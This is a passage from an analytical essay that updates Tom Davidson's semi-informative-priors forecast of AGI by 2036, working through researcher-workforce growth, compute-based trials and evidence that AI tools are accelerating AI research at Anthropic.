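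The workforce would have to grow faster than that, because the cumulative total lags behind the current workforce. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy edition, Davidson compares a field that has always grown by 16% a year with one that grew by 11% until 2020 and by 16% afterwards. The second has fewer past failures but also gets fewer new trials, because its stock of research is large compared with its current workforce. The two effects nearly cancel. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the closed formula gives 9.7% for the first field, and the same method gives 9.6% for the second.

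### The forecast from the end of 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 years of failure, with ten years left before the end of 2036. Keeping all of Davidson's other inputs, the formula becomes:

P = 10k/(300 + 80k)

This gives about 5.0%, compared with 2.6% when counting calendar years. First-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100 give about 2% to 8%. The limit for steady growth is now 10/80, or 12.5%. These new calculations assume that the field kept growing by 11% a year after 2020.

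The probability falls from 8.0% mostly because fewer years are left in the forecast period. A ten-year forecast that counted failures to develop AGI only up to 2020 would have been 5.1%, so the six further years of failure hardly change the forecast.

A sudden boom in hiring would raise the probability only modestly. If the workforce grew by 11% a year until the end of 2026 and by 30% a year for the following decade, it would become almost 14 times as large, but cumulative researcher-years would rise only about sixfold, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 8.3%. Even if the workforce doubled every year for ten years, the chance would be only about 20%.

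### Does each 1% count equally?

The third definition depends on equal percentage rises in A being equally likely to produce AGI. Bloom's evidence on φ can't test this because it concerns how much research each percentage rise takes, not how likely the rise is to produce AGI.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a constant percentage, a definition they call convenient. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this standard, but asks why it should be the benchmark. That question is harder to answer for AI because A has no agreed unit. If A measured performance on some test, the last 1% before human level might matter far more than any earlier 1%.

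Davidson's argument for equal chances is mainly an argument from ignorance, suited to someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires. But it gives strange results if the workforce stops growing, because each 1% rise in the total then takes longer than the one before. If the number of researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then levels off, Davidson finds a 40% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years from 1956 and a 28% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years.

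Few people would defend that last figure as a considered forecast, but this problem matters much less for the next ten years because the implausible results are mostly in the distant future. The assumption that the field was growing steadily before 1956 also has little effect. Starting instead with ten researcher-years at the end of 1956, and no earlier stock, adds a burst of failed trials in the late 1950s but lowers the original forecast for 2036 only from about 8% to 7%.

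### Is 4.3% the right comparison?

The expected growth rate is a much weaker part of the argument. The forecast rises above 4.2% only because AI has grown faster than what it is compared with, so choosing a different comparison can remove the increase entirely.

Ideally, Davidson would have used the average growth rate of the fields from which he took the first-trial probability, but he didn't have that figure. 4.3% is probably too low. It is the growth rate for all US research, so large fields count for more than small ones, which may well grow faster. Some of the fields he used must also have grown very quickly. For example, the first atom bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission.

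As a conservative alternative, Davidson tries 8.6%, near the top of the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues found for individual fields. This lowers the forecast for 2036 from 7.9% to 5.1%. (The heading of this table in his appendix gives the expected growth rate as 4.3%, but that is a labelling mistake. The numbers match the closed formula only at 8.6%.)

| Expected growth of a typical field | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
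|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 6.8%, roughly the growth of research on chips | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| 8.6% | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| 11%, the same as AI | 4.2% | 2.6% |

These figures come from the closed formula, again with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 11% growth in AI. An expected growth rate between 4.3% and 8.6% seems the most defensible, which would put the forecast from the end of 2026 between 3% and 5%.

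### Are all researchers equal?

Newcomers to a fast-growing field may be less able or less experienced than existing researchers, and they may duplicate each other's work. Raising L to a power below 1 in Jones's equation accounts for this, since doubling the number of researchers then less than doubles progress. Davidson notes that this wouldn't change his results if the power were the same in AI as elsewhere, because both growth rates would shrink in the same proportion and k depends only on their ratio.

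But he doesn't measure the two rates in the same way. The 4.3% figure comes from research spending divided by wages, so a less talented researcher who earns less counts for less. The 11% figure comes mainly from counting papers, which gives every paper the same weight. If AI's growth after adjusting for quality were only three quarters of its measured growth, k would fall to about 1.9 and the original forecast would fall from 8.0% to 6.6%. The error could also go the other way, since research spending includes equipment and materials, which a count of papers leaves out.

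### What if people join because AI is working?

The workforce grows partly because AI progresses, but none of Davidson's three trial definitions treats that growth as evidence of progress. This evidence could matter as much as the conversion from years to researchers. Suppose such fast growth is twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Bayes' rule would then raise Davidson's 7.9% to about 15%. The true ratio might be much closer to one, because AI can be profitable, and so attract people, long before it is close to AGI.

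A forecaster who raises the probability of AGI because the number of researchers has grown, then raises it again after leaving isolation and seeing better AI systems, would count much of the same evidence twice. The progress visible in those systems is also what attracted the new researchers.

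## How fast has the AI research workforce grown, and how long can it continue?

Davidson's researcher-based forecast assumes that the AI research workforce grows by 11% a year, but nobody has counted AI researchers every year since 1956. He chose 11% from estimates that range from 3% to 21%:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed AI papers, from the AI Index 2019 | 20 years | 11.4% |
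| Attendance at the largest AI conferences | 2011–2018 | 21% |
| All AI publications in OECD data | 1980–2019 | 9% |
| The same OECD data, most recent decade only | To 2019 | 3% |
| Researchers who published in 2019 (22,400) | From an assumed 10 in 1956 | 13% |
| Researchers worldwide, in a Tencent study (200,000) | From an assumed 10 in 1956 | 17% |
| Toby Ord's lower and upper bounds | – | 3% and 12% |

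Both growth rates depend heavily on the guess that the field had ten researchers in 1956. If it had a hundred, the 13% rate falls to 9%. The size of the field today matters less over such a long period. Tencent's total is nine times the number of published researchers, but the resulting growth rates differ by only four percentage points.

The OECD figures are the hardest to reconcile with the others. Publications grew by 9% a year over the whole period but by only 3% a year in the last decade, which implies growth of about 11% a year until 2009. Yet conference attendance grew by 21% a year for most of that last decade. Perhaps many existing researchers started going to AI conferences, or the OECD's definition of AI missed much of the new work. Peer-reviewed papers are a sensible compromise, because the series is long and peer review limits how fast anyone can publish.

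### Newer figures

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the number of AI publications at about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The number grew by an average of 8.8% a year over that period, but by only 6.3% in 2024.

This series is separate from the one Davidson used. It covers English-language computer science papers, uses an automatic classifier to identify those about AI, and draws about a quarter of its 2024 papers from repositories that don't require peer review. Still, the two growth rates are fairly close. Using 9% instead of 11% would lower his forecast from the end of 2026 by only about half a percentage point.

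Attendance at the conferences that Stanford HAI tracks reached about 101,000 in 2025. Three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (26,380 people), ICLR (11,040) and ICML (8,000), accounted for 45% of the total. A rise in attendance is weak evidence of a rise in the number of researchers, because the total counts people once for each conference they attend and includes those who attend online. ICML's attendance jumped in 2021, probably because the conference was virtual that year. ICCV, a computer vision conference that drew 7,730 people in 2025, adds to the total only in odd-numbered years.

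Stanford HAI also reports a count by the company Zeki Data of people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets, models or inventions. The figures for the 21 countries listed add up to about 523,000 people in 2025, 42% of them in the United States.

Zeki's total is 23 times the 22,400 published researchers of 2019. If both figures measured the same group, it would have grown by 69% a year for six years, far faster than any other measure of the whole field indicates. Most of the difference must come from Zeki's broader definition. Starting from ten people in 1956, Zeki's total implies growth of 17% a year, the same rate as Tencent's. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both totals use a broad definition and both rates rely on the same guess about 1956.

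The AI research workforce as a whole seems to have grown by 9% to 11% a year up to 2024. The much smaller group of people who build the most capable models has grown far faster.

### Researchers at the frontier

Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies produced 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. Companies, however, released 87 of the 95 models from 2025 that Epoch AI selected as notable for reasons such as advancing the state of the art. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95, and universities released one.

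Paper counts also seem to be becoming a less accurate measure of what companies do. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications in 2022 but only six in 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing. A company that stops publishing its best research drops out of a count of papers even if it is hiring quickly.

Staff numbers at AI companies give a rough idea of how fast the research workforce has grown. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled. OpenAI's growth is about 78% a year. But these totals include people who sell products or run the office, and Todd acknowledged that it is hard to say who is really advancing AI capabilities.

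This rapid growth barely affects the total for the whole field. Suppose 10,000 people work at the frontier and their number grows by 78% a year, while the number of other researchers, initially 490,000, grows by 9%. The combined workforce grows by 10.4% in the first year. The 11% estimate is good if a researcher at a leading laboratory contributes about as much towards AGI as anyone else in the field, but far too low if frontier researchers make most of the progress.

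A forecaster who counts only frontier researchers should probably also choose a later start date. OpenAI didn't exist before 2015, so it makes little sense to combine its growth rate with a count of failures that begins in 1956. The leading laboratories also use methods that other researchers developed over decades, so counting only their own researchers would understate how much work has gone into AI.

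### Why papers have stopped tracking people

The number of papers is a good measure of the number of researchers only if each researcher publishes at a fairly steady rate. AI tools have made that assumption much less reliable.

arXiv is a server where researchers post papers, mostly before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by 9.6% a year for eight years and then by 40% a year for two. These figures cover every subject on arXiv, but the AI category grew even faster. Avasthi (2026) notes that its submissions rose more than sixfold in those two years.

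If the AI workforce grew by 10% a year over the same period, each researcher would have submitted about five times as many papers in 2026 as in 2024. Some of the increase probably came from people in other fields who had started writing about AI. But Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author and says AI tools are partly responsible. The practical limit on how quickly one person can write separate papers is no longer clear.

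Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Because the limit applies only to the person submitting, the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

Avasthi objects that someone using AI tools or automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the cap ties the amount of published science to moderators' time. If that's right, many of the extra papers are real research, but they are still poor evidence of how many people are doing it, which Davidson's growth rate is meant to measure.

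The AI Index publication figures end in 2024, before most of this surge, so they remain usable. For later years, payrolls or surveys would be better measures. Counting distinct authors would correct for one person writing more papers, but not for AI tools making it easier for people outside the field to write papers.

### Will enough people keep joining?

The United States has more AI researchers than any other country in Zeki's data, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. This decline affects where researchers work more than how many there are, since someone who stays in India or Germany can still do AI research.

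A worldwide fall in new entrants would matter more because it can slow growth a lot. A workforce that grows by 9% a year while 4% of its members leave needs new entrants equal to 13% of its size each year. If the number of entrants falls by a quarter, growth drops to just under 6%. Growth would keep falling if the number of entrants then stayed flat while the workforce grew.

If such a fall began among students, it would take years to reach the research workforce. In Stanford HAI's data, 42% of American AI authors and inventors have a doctorate and another 34% have a master's degree. Someone who started a degree in 2026 and goes on to a doctorate won't finish until the mid-2030s, so the number of new students is a poor guide to the size of the workforce before 2030.

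### When growth stops

The workforce can't grow by 11% a year forever. At that rate, it would grow from 523,000 people in 2025 to ten million in the early 2050s and exceed the world's present population before 2120. Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off by 2100, the year the United Nations expects the world's population to stop growing. For his forecasts beyond 2036, he assumes that growth slows to about 4% a year.

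In Davidson's model, a constant workforce completes fewer trials each year, because each year's work is a smaller percentage of the cumulative total. After a long period of 11% growth, the total is about ten times the latest year's work. If growth then stops, the total takes ten years to double, and the next doubling takes twenty.

The drop is much steeper after faster growth. This table gives the number of trials per year for a workforce that has grown steadily for a long time and then stays constant:

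| Year | After 11% growth | After 78% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 10.5 | 58 |
| 1st year of constant workforce | 9.5 | 36 |
| 5th year | 6.9 | 15 |
| 10th year | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| 25th year | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 50th year | 1.7 | 1.9 |

These figures follow from Davidson's definition of a trial but aren't in his report. A fast-growing field has done most of its work recently, so its past total is small compared with its current workforce. Once the workforce stops growing, the total quickly becomes larger relative to it. In both columns, trials per year eventually approach 100 divided by the number of years since growth stopped, so the earlier growth rate hardly matters after fifty years.

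Davidson worked out what this does to a forecast made in 1956, if the workforce grows until 2100 and then stays constant. The table shows the chance that AGI takes longer than a given number of years. The first column of percentages counts calendar years instead of research, and all three use his central first-trial probability:

| Years since 1956 | Counting calendar years | 4.3% growth until 2100 | 12.9% growth until 2100 |
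|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| 300 | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 56% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 51% | 32% |
| 80,000 | 0.4% | 46% | 30% |

Rapid workforce growth makes AGI much more likely in the first 150 years, but less likely in later years if it hasn't arrived by then. With 12.9% growth, someone who reached year 150 without AGI would give it about a 13% chance of arriving in the next 150 years, compared with 25% when counting calendar years.

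Davidson welcomes the long tail, because some people may feel that a forecast based on calendar years gives too little probability to very long waits. If the workforce stopped growing in the next decade or two, that would have the same effect on a shorter time scale, and AGI would be less likely in each year that followed.

### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress?

In 2025, Todd argued that computing power and the AI research workforce could both keep growing at their recent rates until about 2028, and that growth would probably slow between 2028 and 2032. AI progress depends on more computing power and better algorithms, and each new algorithm is harder to find than the last, so steady progress requires ever more researchers.

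Training costs set the financial limit. Todd expected the largest training runs to cost about $10 billion by 2028, which the biggest technology companies can afford. Another tenfold increase in scale would require hundreds of billions in investment, and the next would require trillions. Electricity is also a limit, because AI chips might use 4% of the US supply by 2028, and ten times as many would use 40%. TSMC, the main manufacturer, could make five times as many AI chips fairly easily, but making fifty times as many would be very difficult.

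Todd argued that if the research workforce has to double every one to three years, laboratories will eventually run out of talented people to hire. He expected growth to continue easily until the end of the decade, then slow in the early 2030s unless AI systems could replace researchers by then.

Todd concluded that there are roughly two possibilities. In the first, AI becomes good enough by around 2030 to speed up its own development or pay for further growth. In the second, progress slows and the chance of a breakthrough in any given year falls substantially. He thought they were about equally likely, though his estimate for the first varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. He also allowed for a more gradual slowdown, or a delay of several years caused by something like a conflict over Taiwan.

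For the first possibility, Todd was mainly forecasting AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, which is not quite AGI in Davidson's sense. He thought that a system able to do almost all remote work more cheaply than people might take longer.

The evidence on computing power broadly fits Todd's account so far. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, slightly faster than the threefold growth Todd described. The power capacity of AI data centres reached 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, about the peak demand of New York state. If it doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large by 2030. Such a large increase is hard to imagine, so a slowdown around 2030 is plausible, but we can't tell from growth up to 2025 whether one will happen.

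Todd's date for running out of researchers is less certain. Suppose the leading laboratories had 10,000 researchers between them in 2025 and could recruit only from the 523,000 people in Zeki's count. They would employ everyone in that count by 2031 if their research workforce doubled every year, or by 2042 if it doubled every three years. Both rates are within Todd's range, but only the faster one supports a limit in the early 2030s. Laboratories would run short of suitable people before hiring everyone, which brings the limit closer, but they could delay it by training people from other fields.

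Todd's claim that the yearly chance of a breakthrough would fall substantially also depends on which workforce matters. Over ten years, the number of trials per year would fall by half if the whole field stopped growing after a long period of 11% annual growth, and by 85% if the frontier laboratories stopped growing after years of 78% growth. The second case looks much more like the substantial fall Todd described.

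Todd probably overstates the slowdown in one of his figures. He wrote that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold, an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to its successor GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. But if both grew by 50%, their combined effect would grow 2.25-fold a year, and the advance would take about seven years. It would take close to 14 years only if the combined effect grew by 50% a year.

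If research effort is growing unusually fast now and can't keep doing so, AGI should be more likely to arrive in the years before growth slows than in the same number of years afterwards. Davidson's model gives the same result, because it counts fewer trials per year once growth levels off.

But the limits Todd describes don't show that the chance of success by 2030 is anywhere near 50%. He got that figure largely by extrapolating the performance of AI systems, evidence that a forecast based on researcher numbers leaves out. Someone who accepted all these limits but started with Davidson's view of how hard AGI is would still expect the slowdown to come first.

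## What does counting researchers miss when computing power and AI systems do part of the work?

Davidson counts a researcher-year the same whether the researcher had a share of a mainframe in 1960 or a cluster of AI chips and a team of AI agents in 2026. In 2021 he made a separate forecast from computing power, which gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 8%. None of his trials includes research done by AI systems, and by late 2026 such research had become hard to leave out.

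### The largest training run as a trial

Developers *train* a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts the system's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in the size of the largest run so far. He would have preferred to count all the computing power used in AI research, including experiments, but that total is harder to measure and forecast.

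He starts the count with the computing power that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of an operation had fallen by a factor of 10^11, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3. The largest training run had therefore grown by a factor of about 5 × 10^17, or 59 doublings. If the workforce grew by 11% a year, cumulative research doubled fewer than ten times over the same period.

The forecast therefore needs a way to convert between research and computing power. Davidson bases the conversion on the 44-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet, which makes one doubling of research worth about 5.5 doublings of computing power, and he uses 5. He admits that his isolated forecaster shouldn't know about ImageNet, and says the result only lightly anchors his estimate.

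The rest follows from his central first-trial probability, 1/300 per year of typical research. Research in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, so 300 years of it come to about 18 doublings, which are worth 91 doublings of computing power. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

new doublings/(91 + 59 + new doublings)

Davidson expects the price of an operation to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the largest run then costs $100 million, there will have been about 11 new doublings, and the chance is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, there will have been 21, and the chance is 12%. This formula is a reconstruction, but it matches Davidson's own results to within a percentage point:

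| Doublings of computing power worth one doubling of research | AGI by 2036, largest run costs $100 million | AGI by 2036, largest run costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

(The heading of Davidson's second table says $100 million again, but the results are for $100 billion.)

Davidson gives the two spending levels about equal weight, which yields roughly 10%. The rise to 15% comes from comparisons with biology. If a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in its first thirty years. Under one hypothesis, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run is that large. Under another, it has a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41 operations, a rough estimate of the total done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Davidson combines the second hypothesis with a late start date, reasoning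 that nobody could have built AGI before they could afford to run a brain-sized program for two weeks, or about 10^21 operations.

The last version spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41, and puts the other 20% on larger amounts. The three biological versions give about 12%, 17% and 22%, and Davidson's 15% is an average of all four. The results depend mostly on the late start date, because it removes nearly all the failures.

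### How large are training runs now?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated these figures.

A run of 10^26 operations is more than 300 times the size of GPT-3's. If prices have fallen at the rate Davidson projected, it costs about $270 million, well over his conservative figure of $100 million for 2036. But he expects prices to keep falling, so $100 million in 2036 would buy more than six times as many operations. Since the model is based on operations rather than dollars, a run of this size is still within its conservative assumption.

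The $100 billion assumption is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. A single training run would account for only part of that cost, because the same data centres will also run experiments and serve customers for years. Spending on the largest run would have to grow by about 80% a year from $270 million to reach $100 billion in 2036. Epoch AI also warns that the top laboratories may soon use a much larger share of the world's AI computing power, after which their computing power could grow only about as fast as manufacturers make chips.

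If the largest training run by the end of 2026 takes 10^26 operations, about eight of the new doublings have happened without AGI. Some developer may have trained a bigger model, however. Under Davidson's conservative assumption, fewer than three more doublings happen by 2036, and the chance of AGI by then is 1.7%. Under the aggressive assumption, nearly thirteen more happen, and the chance is 7.4%.

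The forecasts change differently in the biological versions. A run of 10^26 is a hundred times the lifetime figure of 10^24, so anyone who gave AGI a 50% chance by that figure should now have much less confidence in the lifetime hypothesis. Under the even spread, each tenfold increase that doesn't produce AGI raises the chance that the next one will, because AGI must lie in the remaining range. That chance was 4% at the start and is 5% after 10^26.

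### Research against computing power

The exchange rate between research and computing power is the weakest part of this calculation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match a model's performance a year later with a sixth of the computation. The ImageNet figure is equivalent to only 1.7-fold a year. If the workforce grew by 11% a year, sixfold gains would make one doubling of research worth about 17 doublings of computing power. Davidson's forecast of roughly 10%, before the biological comparisons, would then fall to about 4%.

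Faster progress lowers the forecast because Davidson starts with a view of how much research AGI needs and converts it into computing power. The more each doubling of research achieves, the more computing power is needed to replace that doubling.

The exchange rate also depends on whose research produced the gains. If most of the gains came from people at the frontier laboratories, and their number grew by 78% a year as OpenAI's staff did, their cumulative work doubled about every 14 months. One doubling of research is then equivalent to only about three doublings of computing power, and the forecast is 12%.

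Epoch AI cautions that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Better training data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most of the gains. Much of the rest may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. If so, research and computing power don't trade off at a fixed rate, because the same discovery produces larger gains for a developer with more computing power.

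Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, yet calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers need computing power mainly for experiments. Davidson's trial counts only the largest run, so it leaves out the experiments that made that run worth doing.

It also gives little information about how developers use the computing power. Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, and in *reinforcement learning* it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists three Claude models that were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better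 than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed these gains.

### Counting both inputs at once

Davidson also suggests a joint trial, in which research and computing power both count. A simple version based on his exchange rate counts each doubling of cumulative research as one unit and each doubling of computing power as a fifth of a unit. By 2020, research had contributed nearly 10 units and computing power 12. By 2036, research adds about 2.4 more, and computing power adds between 2.2 and 4.2, depending on spending. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10% to 14%, compared with 8% from research alone.

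These figures are not Davidson's, and they assume that typical research fields had no comparable growth in the power of their equipment. If those fields did have such growth, the record of past technologies already includes some of its benefit, and the forecast should be lower.

Adding doublings also implies that either input can replace the other without limit, so a field that stopped hiring could keep up its pace just by buying more chips. At the opposite extreme, neither input can replace the other. If a laboratory's ten researchers design a hundred experiments a year and its computers can run only a hundred, hiring ten more researchers would produce two hundred designs, but the laboratory would still run a hundred experiments.

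Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula between these extremes, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

Doubling both labour and the computing power for experiments doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Since AI systems can add a lot of labour quickly, the pace depends heavily on whether computing power keeps up.

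### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR published its conclusions that November.

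The main measurement uses the same capabilities index, which is Anthropic's version of an index Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

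Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, and that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

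For a count of researchers, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought the biggest factor was probably hiring, which a headcount would already include.

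Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have helped determine the exchange rate between research and computing power. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

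Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, although METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

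### From twice the pace to a number of researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has increased research labour by much more than that, perhaps tenfold.

A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose that, before the acceleration, better algorithms were worth two doublings of computing power a year and larger training runs added one. Progress at twice that pace would equal six doublings a year instead of three. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to supply five of those doublings, which is 2.5 times their old contribution. Cotra allows for an increase of two to three times.

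Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that AI increases only the labour. Under these assumptions, making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour.

Tadepalli disputes the assumption about experiments, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them proportionally more computing power. METR ruled out only the growth of training runs. Under Greenblatt's formula, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times the labour if computing power for research doesn't increase in response, but only 2.5 times if it increases in proportion. Tadepalli therefore attributes less than half of the acceleration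 to AI.

This result depends on the price of extra computing power. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If AI is the reason Anthropic bought the extra computing power, AI could reasonably be credited as the cause. But a forecaster who counts labour and computing power separately would count the same chips twice by also including them in AI's labour contribution.

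More direct evidence of how much AI speeds up research is inconclusive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their most capable internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work, but METR considered this very loose evidence. METR (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if coding and other work contribute equally to output and only coding has sped up, output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

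METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomised pilot that gave people one of two Claude models and eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot is better evidence than a poll, but it covers only one task with an easily measured result, and it compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

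That second comparison is becoming hard to make. METR (2026) reported in February that many software developers had declined to join a trial because it would sometimes require them to work without AI. Developers who benefit most from the tools are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the benefit.

### When AI labour outgrows human labour

The estimates so far treat AI as something that makes human researchers faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat AI systems as a workforce of their own. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year and AI cognitive labour grows about 25-fold a year, a growth rate more than 500 times as high. The AI figure is based on growth in training compute, in the computing power that runs AI systems, and in algorithmic efficiency.

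An AI research workforce makes little difference until it is nearly as large as the human one. Suppose AI systems begin with a thousandth of human research capacity, and their capacity grows 25-fold each year. They reach 2.5% of human capacity after one year, 63% after two, and nearly sixteen times human capacity after three. By then, the growth of human research hardly matters.

One critic objected that the two growth rates measure different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit AI systems with every improvement in hardware and algorithms but count only the number of human researchers, who also get better computers and tools each year. The critic also argued that the parts of the 25-fold figure depend on each other. If algorithms stopped improving quickly, investors would probably spend less on computing power, and AI labour would grow more slowly for both reasons.

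In the discussion that followed, a defender of the argument answered that these trends had held over many factors of ten, but agreed that no one could simply assume they would continue. The defender also granted that the slowest tasks can limit overall progress. If AI makes a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher works only 25% faster.

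The critic's first objection seems right, but it weakens the comparison more than the conclusion. Better tools haven't made human researchers anything like 25 times as productive each year, so adjusting for them would still leave a very large gap. It is harder to tell whether AI systems can replace researchers in the tasks that limit progress. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, which suggests that in October 2026 AI systems mostly couldn't replace researchers in those tasks.

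### Adding AI labour to the forecast

Steady growth in effective research effort since 1956 can't raise Davidson's original forecast above 20%, but a sharp acceleration can. For example, effort might grow by 11% a year until the end of 2026 and then triple every year because AI systems do more and more of the work.

At the end of 2026, the field's past research equals about 9.6 years of work at the current pace. Ten years of tripling add about 54,000 more, so the cumulative total rises roughly 5,600-fold. A typical field, growing by 4.3% a year, would need 205 years for the same rise. By the end of 2026, AI has already done the equivalent of 173 typical years without success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore:

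205/(300 + 173 + 205)

This is 30%, compared with 5% if growth had stayed at 11%. The same method gives results for other kinds of acceleration, all assuming that 2026 ends without AGI:

| Effective research effort after 2026 | Rise in cumulative total by 2036 | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 11% a year | 2.8-fold | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Jumps tenfold at once, then grows by 11% a year | 19-fold | 8.4% | 13% |
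| Triples every year | 5,600-fold | 9.7% | 30% |
| Grows tenfold every year | 450-million-fold | 23% | 50% |

The first-trial probability still matters a lot. If effort triples every year, the chance by 2036 is 15% with 1/1000 and 43% with 1/100.

The second row assumes a tenfold increase in labour, similar to Cotra's estimate, but applies it to every AI researcher in the world. If only 10,000 frontier researchers out of 500,000 became ten times as productive, total effort would rise by 18%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.5% instead of 5.0%. If everyone's labour rose tenfold but computing power for experiments stayed on its old path, Greenblatt's formula gives a 3.5-fold rise in research, and the chance would be 9%.

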